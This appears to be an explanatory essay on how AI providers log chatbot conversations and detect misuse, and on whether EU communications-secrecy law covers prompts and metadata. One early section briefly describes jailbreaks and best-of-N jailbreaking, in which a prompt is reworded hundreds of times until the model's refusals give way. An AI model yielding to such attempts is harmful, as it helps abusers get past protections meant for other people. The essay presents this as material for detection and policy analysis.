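# Content and metadata in AI conversation logs: can providers detect misuse without reading prompts?

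## How AI providers log conversations and look for misuse

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft run large language models on servers, and users exchange text with the models over the internet. Each exchange leaves the company with content and metadata. Content is the prompt, any attached file and the model's response. Metadata is other data about the exchange, such as the account, time, length and network address. Similarly, European law has long protected the contents of a letter more strongly than the writing on its envelope.

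The provider, the company that runs the model and receives the prompts, also searches its traffic for misuse, meaning use of the service to cause harm or in a way that breaks the provider's rules. Providers currently do this mostly by using automated systems to read the content. Whether they could use metadata instead, without reading prompts and responses, depends first on where prompts are readable and what the provider logs.

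### The path of a request

A prompt starts as plain text on a phone or laptop. The provider's own chat app sends it straight to the provider. Often, though, a customer of the provider can also read it. These customers are organisations that buy access to the model, either to build it into a product or to give accounts to their staff. A customer with its own product receives the prompt in readable form before the provider does, and can log it under its own rules. A customer that buys accounts can retrieve the text afterwards. OpenAI offers enterprise customers a platform that keeps conversation logs for 30 days, and advises those that want them for longer to download them continuously.

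A developer may give the AI provider quite little information about its users. OpenAI recommends that developers send a "safety identifier" with each request, a fixed code for each end user. The developer makes it by hashing the person's email address or internal user ID, which means computing a short value that is always the same for the same input. OpenAI can then block one troublesome user without cutting off the whole product or receiving the email address.

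Ordinary web encryption (HTTPS) protects the text of a request from the user's device to the first machine that decrypts it. Network companies along the way can see which addresses are exchanging data and how much, but not the text. For OpenAI's American and European regional addresses, the first machine to decrypt belongs to Cloudflare, a network contractor. From that point on, machines run by or for the provider can read the request.

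AI providers can log conversations by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes how a load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic among servers, can log thousands of requests wholesale while someone is troubleshooting it. According to the paper, a software update may also add logging by mistake, and an administrator backing up data during an outage may copy users' text. Apple was promoting a rival design, but these are fairly ordinary ways for logs to arise, and none requires anyone to decide to read conversations.

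Next, the provider's servers check the account and count usage for billing, which doesn't require the conversation's content. A safety check may also run before the user sees any of the response. OpenAI began sorting requests by risk level with GPT-5. When it suspects a user of breaking its policies, it can delay the response while it runs another check, and the response doesn't start if the request fails.

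The prompt then reaches the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, where it must be readable. The model turns the text into large arrays of numbers. The provider may keep some of these arrays, called key/value tensors, after the model answers so that a later request with the same opening runs faster. OpenAI may store them in encrypted form on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours.

The response returns by the same route, and copies of the exchange may then be stored in two places. One is what OpenAI calls application state, the data a feature needs to work. OpenAI's Responses API, which lets developers' programs use its models, stores response data for at least 30 days by default. The other is the abuse monitoring log, which can hold prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. OpenAI keeps this log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs the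 data to protect its services or other people from harm. If the model used an outside tool, the tool's operator also received part of the conversation and applies its own rules to it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has similar retention periods for ordinary traffic and far longer ones for suspect traffic. It normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Consumers can delete their own chats, which are then removed from back-end storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Under both policies, if an automated system flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. Anthropic can therefore have a record that a conversation scored as harmful for five years after deleting the text needed to check the score.

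### What providers look for, and how

Providers repeatedly report several kinds of misuse. Fraudsters use the models to write scam messages, which OpenAI explicitly forbids. A few users seek help in planning violence. Others upload or try to produce sexual images of children. Some users, innocently or not, ask for knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Hackers use models to break into computers, to spy or to extort money. Competitors may collect a model's answers in bulk and train a copy on them. Much of this misuse begins with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's refusals.

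Some misuse is hard to see in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits hundreds of slightly reworded versions of one prompt until one works. Each version may look like a clumsy question. The company argues that its systems can also detect state espionage and data extortion only by examining many requests together, and gives this as its reason for storing them.

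The basic tool is the classifier, an automated system that reads an exchange and assigns it a label or score. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, says its classifiers sort prompts and responses by category of harm and rate their severity. A second program then checks how often harmful material appears in a customer's use, how severe it is, and whether the conduct looks deliberate, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. Either stage can flag an exchange. Microsoft may sample flagged exchanges for review, usually by another language model. If that model is unavailable or its confidence is too low, an authorised employee may read the prompts and responses, from a secured workstation and with a team manager's approval, and confirm or correct the label.

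A flag therefore indicates only suspected misuse. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. But a flag can have consequences without human involvement. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access when suspicious cybersecurity activity in a customer's traffic passes a set threshold, and may do so for the entire organisation if the customer has not supplied safety identifiers.

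In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement about violence and ChatGPT, OpenAI says that trained staff review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a signal without identifying intent. Reviewers may dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for closer investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Microsoft, which exempts some customers with highly confidential data from human review, likewise warns that detection "may be less accurate" without it, but does not say by how much.

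### The provider as addressee, and three senses of "sealed"

A postal carrier can deliver a letter without opening it because the address is on the outside, and a telephone company can connect a call without listening to it. Some messaging services use end-to-end encryption to separate delivery from content in a similar way, so that only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. Apple's iMessage works this way, and Apple cannot read the messages sent through it.

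Unlike a messaging service, an AI provider runs the model that receives the user's messages. As Apple explains, a large model in a data centre needs unencrypted access to a request to answer it, which rules out end-to-end encryption like iMessage's. Since some of the provider's machines must read the prompt, the remaining questions are who else reads it, what the provider keeps, and for how long.

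A conversation can be "sealed" in three senses. It can be *not stored*, meaning the provider keeps no copy after returning the answer. It can be *closed to people*, meaning no employee can read it, though copies may exist. Or it can be *closed to every machine except the model that answers*, meaning no separate classifier reads it either.

OpenAI offers zero data retention to approved business customers. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company promises not to retain these customers' prompts or responses after processing and not to let its staff review them. Automated safety systems still evaluate every interaction as it happens. Both promises have an exception: OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person reviews them, because the law requires the company to report such material.

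Under a rule Anthropic introduced in June 2026 for its most capable models, the company stores prompts and responses for 30 days, including those from organisations that previously had zero data retention. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access through a controlled process, for example after a conversation is flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the rule as of November 2026, when it applied to the widely available Claude Fable 5.2, among other models. At that time, the company was giving some customers a temporary option of zero retention for their internal applications. Classifiers check all traffic as it arrives, whether or not a customer has that option.

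Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs iPhone and Mac features that are too demanding for the device, comes nearest to all three senses. The device checks that certain servers run software Apple has published, then encrypts each request so that only those servers can open it. Load balancers don't have the keys. The server deletes the request after answering, and Apple has left out the remote login that administrators normally use. Requests pass through a third-party relay that hides the user's network address from Apple's server and cannot read the content.

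Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the device-side software to test how far this holds. They point out that the server sees the request and that no cryptographic protocol can force it to delete what it saw, so deletion depends on the software. The design also gives Apple few ways to counter misuse. Apple can limit how many access tokens it issues to a device and block the device from getting more, but it had not yet built the other abuse controls the protocol allows. The researchers found that single-use tokens worked two to five times. They also connected their own chatbot to the system, on a Mac with a security protection switched off, and ran whole benchmarks through it, a use Apple does not intend.

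The service's narrow scope has probably helped limit misuse so far. Apple's apps use it for tasks such as summarising an email or making a table, and it has no general chat window. But Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes extending the design to Google's data centres for harder work, including complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates tools. Abusers would have more to gain from a more capable model with the same privacy protections.

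### How private the content is

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much private data people type into chatbots, using conversations that had become public. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot each let users create a public link to a conversation, and search engines and web archives had recorded many of these links. In August 2025 the researchers found 123,961 links and retrieved 102,627 conversations. They could analyse 100,342 of these, of which 87% came from ChatGPT.

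The researchers kept only the users' messages, not the chatbots' responses. Pattern-matching software first looked for items with a fixed form, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced them with hashed placeholders. A language model running on the researchers' own machine then searched the text for 44 types of private data. It found private data in 8,131 conversations, or 8%. Most findings were places or personal details such as names and jobs; health made up about 3%, and passwords and other login data another 3%. Private data was more common in long conversations. It appeared in 20% of the 2,036 conversations that the researchers had to split up for processing because of their length, and 60% of the disclosures in those came in the last quarter of the conversation.

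The 8% figure is rough. Three privacy experts checked the model's work on 200 conversations. The model had missed 31 of the 100 in which they found private data and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. If it had wrongly flagged 14% of all the conversations without private data, it would have raised more flags than it did, so the 200 were evidently harder than average. The researchers also left out religion, political opinion and sexual orientation, which people mostly reveal indirectly, and did not analyse uploaded files.

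Shared chats are also not a random sample of all chats, because somebody chose to create a link to each one, although not everyone understood that the chats could then appear in search results. OpenAI had offered an option to make shared chats discoverable, with fine print about search engines, but later withdrew it. TechSpot's *Thousands of private ChatGPT conversations found via Google search after feature mishap* describes users' shock at finding personal information in Google's results. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* covers another collection of such chats, in which reporters found what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts and people trying to understand their relationships.

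Mollaeefar and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound because people choose which chats to share, and the chats they keep private probably contain more private details. That seems likely, but they had no unshared chats to compare with. Their result could also be too high if people are more willing to share long working sessions, where private details accumulate.

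## How European law protects letters, traffic data and location data

European postal services guaranteed confidentiality before any constitution required it. *The Right to Communications Confidentiality in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen, 2019) traces these guarantees to medieval trade. Merchants depended on the post for news from the main trading centres, so they had to trust the people carrying it. Rulers first licensed the business to private families such as Thurn und Taxis and later took it over for the income, starting with Louis XI of France in 1464. Running the post also let governments open letters, which they habitually did across Europe before the French Revolution.

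Several early drafts of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man (1789) included the secrecy of letters. The drafters considered it part of the freedom to express opinions, and dropped it from the final text because the article on free expression already seemed to cover it. Most nineteenth-century European constitutions included it as a limit on the state, and some countries later extended it to the telegraph and telephone. After the Second World War, international treaties reclassified it as a privacy right.

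The most important of these treaties is the European Convention on Human Rights (1950), whose Article 8 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against the states that signed the Convention, allows an interference with this right only if it meets three conditions. A sufficiently precise law with safeguards against abuse must permit the interference. The interference must serve an aim listed in the article, such as national security or the prevention of crime. It must also be necessary in a democratic society, and therefore proportionate.

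The court has interpreted "correspondence" broadly. It added telephone calls in 1978, email and internet use in 2007, and instant messages in 2017, and it protects business letters as well as private ones. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen point out that protecting only private messages would be self-defeating, because someone would have to read a message to find out whether it was protected.

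The EU has its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets it. Article 7 of the Charter repeats the Convention right almost word for word, but replaces "correspondence" with "communications". A separate article protects personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts that right into effect.

Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen argue that the secrecy of communications protects privacy, free expression and trust in the carrier. Messages contain private thoughts, and people who expect the authorities to read them will write less freely. The concern for trust comes from merchants. Anyone who hands a message to a carrier loses control of it, and will use the service less if the carrier seems unsafe. Trust also explains why the right covers messages without personal data. A company's order to buy shares may contain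 no personal data and so fall outside the GDPR, but the company still needs the carrier to keep it confidential.

Article 8 of the Convention binds states, so nobody can use it to sue a company. But a state can breach it by failing to protect people from one another, so governments have to pass laws limiting what private carriers may do with the messages they handle.

### What carriers may do with messages and data

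The main EU law of this kind is the *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), usually called the ePrivacy Directive. Member states must write its rules into national law, which users normally rely on against a company. The directive was designed for telephone companies and internet access providers, but it can now cover messaging and webmail services too. Whether it covers conversations with an AI model is a separate question. The European Commission proposed a more modern replacement in 2017 but withdrew it in 2025 after years of disagreement (Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati, *Europe’s cookie law is really a law about surveillance*, 2026).

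The directive defines a communication as information that a limited number of parties exchange over a public communications service. Traffic data is any data processed to convey a communication or to bill for it. The directive's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the rules, give examples such as routing, time, duration and volume. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the recitals in its annotated copy of the text, *Directive on privacy and electronic communications and the digital Omnibus* (2025). According to one recital, an address or number that the sender supplies may be part of the communication, while the network's translation of that address may be traffic data, so the legal distinction doesn't exactly match the one between a letter and its envelope.

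Article 5(1) requires member states to ensure the confidentiality of communications "and the related traffic data". They must prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, tapping, storing or otherwise intercepting either one without the users' consent. A carrier may store a message for as long as necessary to deliver it. A separate exception lets businesses record communications as evidence of a transaction, where the law authorises it.

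Under **Article 6**, a carrier must erase traffic data or make it anonymous once it no longer needs the data for transmission. Transmission of a telephone call ends when either person hangs up, and transmission of an email ends when the recipient collects it.

The largest exception is billing. A carrier may keep the traffic data it needs for a bill until the customer can no longer challenge the bill and the carrier can no longer pursue payment. With the customer's prior consent, it may also use traffic data for marketing or for extra services. Only staff who handle certain tasks, including billing, managing traffic, answering customers and detecting fraud, may work with the data, and only as far as those tasks require.

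Recital 29 describes fraud narrowly, which makes the rules' reference to it less useful to a company searching its records for misuse. A carrier may use billing data to detect and stop fraud "consisting of unpaid use" of the service, such as a customer finding a way to make free calls. This gives much weaker support for searching everyone's traffic data to find paying customers who defraud pensioners by telephone. The recital also allows a carrier to examine traffic data for technical faults, but only in individual cases. Recital 30 adds that activities beyond transmission and billing should use aggregated data that nobody can connect to a particular user, or require consent. Recitals guide courts in reading the rules but are not rules themselves, so they leave some room for argument.

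**Article 9** covers location data, which shows where a user's device is, unless it is also traffic data. The rough location a mobile network needs to connect a call counts as traffic data and falls under Article 6. A more precise position, such as one used to give a driver directions, falls under Article 9. The carrier may process it only in anonymous form or with the user's consent, and only for as long as the service requires. Users who consent must still be able to switch the processing off temporarily, free of charge. Article 9 has no exception for billing, but states may let emergency services receive a caller's location without consent.

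For carriers, content and traffic data differ mostly in their permitted uses. Article 5(1) makes both confidential, but Article 6 lets a carrier keep traffic data for some purposes of its own. The directive has no comparable list of uses for content beyond delivery and the recording of business transactions. The rules differ largely because carriers need some traffic data to do their job. A telephone company that charges by the minute, for example, has to know how long a call lasted.

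### Who can make exceptions

**Article 15(1)** allows member states to restrict these rights and duties by legislation. Any restriction must be necessary, appropriate and proportionate in a democratic society, and must serve one of the listed purposes: national security, defence, public security, or dealing with criminal offences or unauthorised use of the communications system. For instance, a state may require carriers to retain data for a limited period.

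Only legislatures have this power, so a company cannot grant itself an exception, even for a good reason. For example, some messaging and webmail companies voluntarily scanned users' messages for child sexual abuse material and relied on the GDPR for permission. Once the ePrivacy rules also covered their services, that permission was no longer enough. As Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati explain, the EU had to pass a temporary exemption in 2021 so that the companies could continue, and it has since renewed the exemption twice. The exemption permits scanning under certain conditions but does not require it.

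In November 2025 the Commission proposed another change, the Digital Omnibus. It would move much of the law on reading data from a user's device from the ePrivacy Directive to the GDPR. That law is the source of Europe's cookie banners. The proposal leaves Articles 5(1), 6 and 9 of the Directive as they are.

### How much more protection content gets

The courts have developed most of the distinction between content and metadata in cases about states, because governments have repeatedly ordered carriers to keep records for the police. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice considered an EU directive that required telephone and internet companies to store every customer's traffic and location data for up to two years. The Charter permits proportionate limits on a right, but a law that destroys the right's essence is invalid however useful it may be. The Court held that the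 directive left the essence of privacy intact because it did not let authorities learn the content of communications, but struck it down as a disproportionate interference.

The Court reached the opposite conclusion about content a year later, in *Schrems I* (2015). The case concerned Safe Harbor, an arrangement for sending personal data to companies in the United States, where intelligence agencies appeared to have access to communications on a massive scale. The Court held that legislation allowing public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. This ruling is the strongest legal support for treating content differently from metadata.

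The Court has since built on these two rulings to rank kinds of data by how strongly it protects them, as *A 'necessary and limited development' of the data retention case law* (Robinson, 2025) sets out. A state may never order carriers to store everyone's content in advance. It may order them to keep every customer's name and contact details, and may use these against any crime, however minor. Traffic and location data lie in between. The first of two judgments called *La Quadrature du Net*, from 2020, allows a state to order the storage of everyone's traffic and location data only when it faces a genuine and serious threat to national security, and only for a limited time. To fight serious crime, the state must target the storage, for example at particular people or areas.

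The 2020 judgment also covered automated analysis, in which a state requires carriers to run software over all their users' traffic and location data to look for suspicious patterns. The Court allowed this only during a serious threat to national security, and required a person to re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone. It considered the analysis a particularly serious interference because it covers everybody, even though it doesn't involve reading messages.

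Other rulings suggest that the gap is narrower than the word "essence" implies. In the oldest, *Malone* (1984), the Strasbourg court considered British records of the numbers dialled from a telephone. The court distinguished these records from interception because a telephone company may legitimately collect them to charge customers correctly. But it called the numbers dialled "an integral element" of telephone communications, and held that giving the records to the police without the subscriber's consent interfered with Article 8 rights. In *Copland* (2007), the court extended protection to metadata about email and internet use.

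In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), a challenge to Swedish and British retention laws, the Court of Justice ruled that states may not impose a blanket duty to store everyone's traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. The court said such data can be used to build a profile of a person that is "no less sensitive" than the content of their communications. For example, a list of calls to a hospital's cancer department can suggest a diagnosis. The ruling also required a court or an independent body to approve police access to the data in advance, except in urgent cases.

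*Tele2* still distinguishes content from metadata, however. A couple of paragraphs after that comparison, the Court repeated that retaining data without content leaves the essence of the right untouched. The comparison also concerns a large set of records about one person, taken together, so it offers little guidance on a single line in a log.

In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber examined Britain's bulk interception of communications, which Edward Snowden had exposed. The court was not persuaded that collecting communications data in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. It reasoned that content may be encrypted or reveal nothing of interest, while the accompanying data can show who the parties are, where they are and what equipment they use. In bulk, such data can reveal a person's contacts and movements. The court therefore assessed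 both under the same safeguards, though it allowed states to treat communications data differently from content after collection. It found that the British system lacked sufficient safeguards but did not prohibit bulk interception altogether, which is hard to reconcile with the strict position on content in *Schrems I*.

German constitutional law goes furthest in treating content and metadata alike. Article 10 of the German constitution protects the secrecy of correspondence, post and telecommunications. The Federal Constitutional Court has long held that this covers the circumstances of a communication as well as its content, including who contacted whom, when and how often, and even unanswered calls. In 2010 the court struck down a German law requiring companies to store traffic data for six months. It left room for such storage under much stricter limits on use and very high security,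 and mentioned separate storage, strong encryption and tamper-proof logging among the possible measures. It also set looser conditions for identifying the user of an internet address that the authorities already knew.

EU law still gives content one clear extra protection. A serious enough threat can justify storing everyone's traffic data for a time, but never everyone's messages. In other cases, the courts increasingly consider how much a set of records reveals about a person, and that depends largely on which records someone can combine.

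### The Hadopi ruling and watertight separation

Hadopi was a French agency that pursued people who shared films and music without permission. It is now part of a larger regulator, Arcom, which runs the same system. Organisations representing copyright holders watch file-sharing networks and collect the IP addresses of people uploading protected works. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection but contains no name. Arcom sends the address to the internet access provider, which looks up the customer. The customer first receives a warning, then a second warning for another infringement within a year. A third case can go to a prosecutor, either as gross negligence, with a fine of up to €3,000, or as counterfeiting, with up to three years in prison.

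The provider can answer only if it has recorded which customer had which address and when, because many customers' addresses change. French law made providers keep such records for everyone. But IP addresses are traffic data, and in 2020 the Court of Justice had allowed states to require their general retention only to fight serious crime or protect national security. Sharing a film is not usually a serious crime or a threat to national security. Digital rights groups, including La Quadrature du Net, challenged the system.

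The Court of Justice's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), usually known as the Hadopi ruling, upheld the French approach on conditions. All 27 judges heard the case, which is very rare. The Court held that storing everyone's IP addresses is a serious interference only when the data could support "precise conclusions" about someone's private life, for example through a detailed profile. If national law rules out such conclusions, a state may require storage to fight even minor offences, and an agency may obtain the names behind the addresses.

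The ruling depends on how providers store the data. *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases*, an account in the European criminal law journal eucrim, lists four requirements. Providers must keep identity data, IP addresses, other traffic data and location data completely separate from one another. A secure and reliable computer system must make this separation "genuinely watertight". An IP address may be linked to an identity only through a technical process that doesn't weaken the separation. A public authority other than the one seeking the data must regularly check that the separation works.

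EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), an analysis by a European network of digital rights groups, compares the result to a black box. An authorised person enters an IP address and a time, and gets back a name. Nobody should be able to use the same system to look up everything the named person did online last month.

An ordinary server log would fail this test. Each line typically lists an account, an IP address, a time and the size of a request together, which combines the data that the Court wants kept apart. Splitting the columns into separate files wouldn't help much if every file used the same account number, because anyone with two files could rejoin them. The provider would probably need a different identifier in each store, with the key that connects them under separate control. Two records with the same precise timestamp may still be easy to match.

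Separating account, address and location data more strictly leaves a provider less able to detect misuse from those records. Several useful warning signs, such as one account connecting from many distant places within an hour, appear only when somebody combines them. The Court did not have to consider this problem, because Hadopi already had evidence of an infringement and needed only a name.

The ruling also bars officials from disclosing which files the named person accessed, except to refer the case to a prosecutor. They may not track the person's path across the internet, or use the address for anything other than identifying its holder and taking possible action. If the separation is in place, officials usually do not need advance approval from a court or independent body to request a name.

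Officials need approval at the third stage, when they want to link a repeat infringer's identity with the titles of the works involved. By then the agency has a small record of what the person watches or listens to, which could reveal things such as political opinions or sexual orientation. A computer may not decide alone, because the decision requires weighing the investigation against the person's privacy. According to Robinson, if the link would allow precise conclusions about the person's private life, the reviewer must refuse it for gross negligence but may allow it for counterfeiting, which a state may treat as serious. An independent body must also regularly inspect the agency's data system for abuse and check how reliably it detects infringements.

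On the same day, in *Bolzano*, the Court ruled on a case in which Italian prosecutors wanted telephone records to investigate thefts of mobile phones. It held that a reviewing court must be able to refuse access if an offence is clearly not serious, even where national law classifies it as serious. Without such a check, a government could get around the rules on traffic data by raising the maximum sentence for petty crimes.

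### Objections to the ruling

The Court's main argument was that, for an offence committed entirely online, the IP address may be the only way to identify the offender, and refusing access would create a risk of "systemic impunity". EDRi disputes this and argues that investigators could instead follow the digital traces of the most active uploaders. EDRi regards the extra work per suspect as an advantage because it would force the agency to choose its targets rather than send millions of automated requests a year.

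La Quadrature du Net, one of the losing applicants, accuses the Court in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) of opening the way to mass surveillance of the internet by no longer treating access to IP addresses as serious by default. It is right that the default changed, but the judgment still makes ordinary retention unlawful if the data isn't properly separated. The objection is stronger if nobody enforces the conditions. EDRi thinks that internet providers' current systems are unlikely to meet them, and that governments may use the ruling to defend their existing laws while ignoring the technical requirements.

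EDRi also points to *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), in which the Strasbourg court considered how police had obtained the name behind an IP address. The police already knew what files the person had shared, so the name exposed details of that person's interests and intimate life. Most investigations resemble this case more than Hadopi's first warning letter, since the police usually ask who was behind an address because they know what somebody did with it. Similarly, if an AI provider's automated system had already flagged a conversation, the account name could expose a great deal, even though it is among the least sensitive data on Robinson's scale.

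Robinson also points out that the Court wants to prevent precise conclusions about private life, but never makes clear whether the company storing the data, the investigators who receive it, or both might draw them. Controls on what leaves the company might be enough if the concern covers only investigators, but if it extends to the company, separation has to keep the provider's own staff and software from drawing such conclusions.

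### A proposal to extend separation to all traffic data

A pending Belgian case may soon test separation on a much larger scale, for a purpose close to misuse detection. Under a 2022 Belgian law, communications providers keep certain traffic and location data to combat fraud, malicious use of the network and breaches of network security. The Belgian Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether parts of the law comply with EU law. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion in the case (C-661/24) on 3 September 2026. Advocates general advise the judges, who often follow their opinions but don't have to.

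Szpunar proposes extending the Hadopi approach from IP addresses to all traffic and location data, according to the Court of Justice's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). A state could then require providers to keep such data about everyone, for the purposes listed in the ePrivacy Directive, if watertight separation prevented any combined use throughout the storage period and the retention went no further than strictly necessary. The Belgian law fails his test because it allows providers to keep a very broad range of data without requiring real separation, and in some circumstances lets them decide which data they need and extend the storage period.

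Berthélémy and Lund (2026), who work for digital rights organisations, oppose the proposal in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*. They see the opinion as support for the Commission's plans for a new EU law on data retention. Belgium's record gives them some reason for concern. Its two previous retention laws were struck down after rulings of the Court of Justice, and Berthélémy and Lund argue that the current law's geographical "targeting" covers almost the whole country.

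The proposal is also poorly suited to detecting fraud and network attacks. Hadopi only needed to link an IP address to a name. Detection often requires comparing who connected, from where, when and how much, and Szpunar would prohibit combining the data in this way. A provider might therefore keep the data lawfully under his test but be unable to use it for the detection that justified keeping it. The case was still undecided when Berthélémy and Lund wrote on 20 November 2026, so the Hadopi ruling remains limited to IP addresses and the identities behind them.

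The table lists the current EU rules. The first two rows cover what private carriers may do, and the last two cover what states may demand.

| | Content | Traffic data | Location data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carriers: default rule** | Confidential. No listening, storage or other interception without the users' consent. | Equally confidential. Erase or anonymise once transmission no longer requires it. | If needed for transmission, treat as traffic data. Otherwise process only anonymously or with consent. |
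| **Carriers: permitted uses** | Storage needed for delivery; legally authorised recording of business transactions. | Billing, including stopping unpaid use; individual technical faults; marketing and extra services with consent. | Extra services the user has agreed to, for as long as necessary; emergency calls where national law allows. |
| **States: ordering storage** | Never for everyone in advance. | For everyone only during a serious national security threat; targeted storage for serious crime. IP addresses for any crime, with watertight separation. | Same as traffic data, without the special rule for IP addresses. |
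| **States: conditions for access** | A precise law, a legitimate aim, proportionality and safeguards. No generalised access. | Generally serious crime or national security, with prior independent review. Identity behind an IP address for any crime, usually without prior review if separation holds. | Generally serious crime or national security, with prior independent review. |

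## Whether communications secrecy covers a conversation with an AI

The ePrivacy Directive's secrecy rules probably do not cover a conversation between one person and a chatbot. They clearly cover messages between people, including many that an AI reads or helps to write. Cases in between are unsettled, because the legislation predates today's chatbots and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on such a case.

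The directive imposes duties on providers of electronic communications services. The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, widened that term to include "interpersonal communications services", such as messaging apps. The change took effect on 21 December 2020, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *A tale of two directives*.

### The definition

Under Article 2(5) of the Code, the provider of an interpersonal communications service must normally receive remuneration, which can include personal data or exposure to advertising, so a free chatbot could meet this condition. The service must enable a direct and interactive exchange of information "between a finite number of persons". The people who start or join the communication must determine who receives it, which rules out broadcasting.

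The definition excludes services that enable communication between people "merely as a minor ancillary feature" tied to another service. Recital 17 of the Code limits this exception to unusual cases, in which people cannot technically use the feature without the main service. It gives the chat channel in an online game as a possible example.

In the same recital, "persons" means natural persons, or human beings, but communications with companies are also included if a human being is on at least one side. Websites, social networks and exchanges between machines are excluded. The boundaries were unclear even before chatbots. *ePrivacy*, a set of lecture slides by Zwenne (2024), lists WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram as examples but has question marks after Facebook and Twitter.

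Article 2(4) is another obstacle to coverage because it excludes services that provide the content sent over a network or exercise editorial control over it. A chatbot generates half of the conversation, unlike a telephone company, which neither provides nor edits what callers say.

### A person alone with a chatbot

A chatbot conversation is interactive, and the user chooses to start it, but it is harder to show that the conversation is between "persons". The best argument for coverage relies on the recital about companies. The user is a human being and the provider is a legal person, so the user is arguably writing to OpenAI much as a customer emails a bank, and that email is protected even if software answers it.

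But in the bank's case a separate mail company carries the message, and the secrecy rules bind that company. A chatbot provider doesn't connect its user to anyone else. Its service looks more like a website with a form, and it also supplies the content of every response, which Article 2(4) excludes. These objections seem stronger in most of the cases people mean when they talk about ChatGPT or Claude.

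The argument for coverage also implies that the provider may read the prompts. Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive stops outsiders from intercepting a message but lets the recipient read it. If the provider is the other "person" in the conversation, it is also the recipient. A user could reply that the prompt was meant for the model and not for the company's safety staff, but the directive has no rule that separates one department of a recipient from another.

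The internet access company that carries the request across the network has a settled duty to keep it confidential, whatever the chatbot's own legal status.

### An assistant inside a messaging app

Communications secrecy covers messages between people in WhatsApp or a similar app, even if the app adds an assistant. A private thread with the assistant is harder to classify. The assistant appears in the same contact list as the user's friends, so the user may reasonably expect the same secrecy for both. But the definition depends on what a service does, and this thread doesn't connect the user to another person. The exception for minor features doesn't bring the thread under the rules either, since it can only exclude small messaging features.

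The assistant may also read messages that other people wrote, for example when a user asks for a summary of a family chat. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) points out that a user who pastes messages into a chatbot does not strictly break end-to-end encryption, though the user may betray a confidence. An app that copies the messages itself has to preserve the encryption's guarantees, and the simplest way is to run the assistant on the user's device.

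Their question "Whose bot is it?" also matters for secrecy law. An assistant that serves only the user is like a secretary who opens the recipient's post. If the company also uses the text for training or to look for misuse, it becomes an extra reader, and Article 5(1) arguably requires the consent of everyone in the chat. Knodel and Fábrega recommend that providers use encrypted content only to fulfil the request of the user it belongs to, which would rule out a separate search for misuse. This recommendation to companies and regulators is not existing law.

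### A group chat with an AI member

The human members of a group chat are a finite number of persons who choose their recipients, so their messages to one another remain covered. The dispute is over whether the company that runs the AI can be treated as another member. One argument for this is that participants may add whomever they like, and a new human member could read everything from then on. But one member may have added the AI without asking the others, and the company may run classifiers on the messages and log them, which a human member would not normally do.

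This objection is strongest when the same company runs both the AI and the messaging app. If one member's choice were enough, that company could gain access to a whole group's messages by persuading one member to turn on the assistant.

A chatbot provider may also let several people share a conversation with its model. It could argue that the exchange between those people is a minor feature of the chatbot. That argument might succeed if they only take turns giving instructions. The exception for minor features fits poorly if they mostly talk to each other and could do so just as well in an ordinary messaging app. The provider could then owe secrecy duties for shared chats while its ordinary chats stay outside the rules.

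### An agent that sends email

Once an agent hands an email to a mail service, the service must protect it like any other email. But the user's instructions to the agent are probably outside the secrecy rules, because they pass between one person and an AI provider. The same sentence could therefore have weaker protection as a draft in the AI provider's log than as a sent message on the mail service's server.

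It is less clear who determines the recipients if a user asks the agent to find ten suppliers and request quotes. The software picks the addresses, but the user started the communication and set the criteria. Treating this as the user's choice seems right, since a letter does not lose its secrecy because a secretary looked up the address. If two agents negotiate by email and no human reads the result, a provider could cite the Code's exclusion of exchanges between machines. The people the agents act for could answer that the machines are only their tools.

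An AI agent that reads a user's inbox also reads mail from people who never accepted its provider's terms. The user may generally let a helper read delivered mail, but that permission doesn't obviously cover the provider's own uses of the mail.

### What governs the provider otherwise

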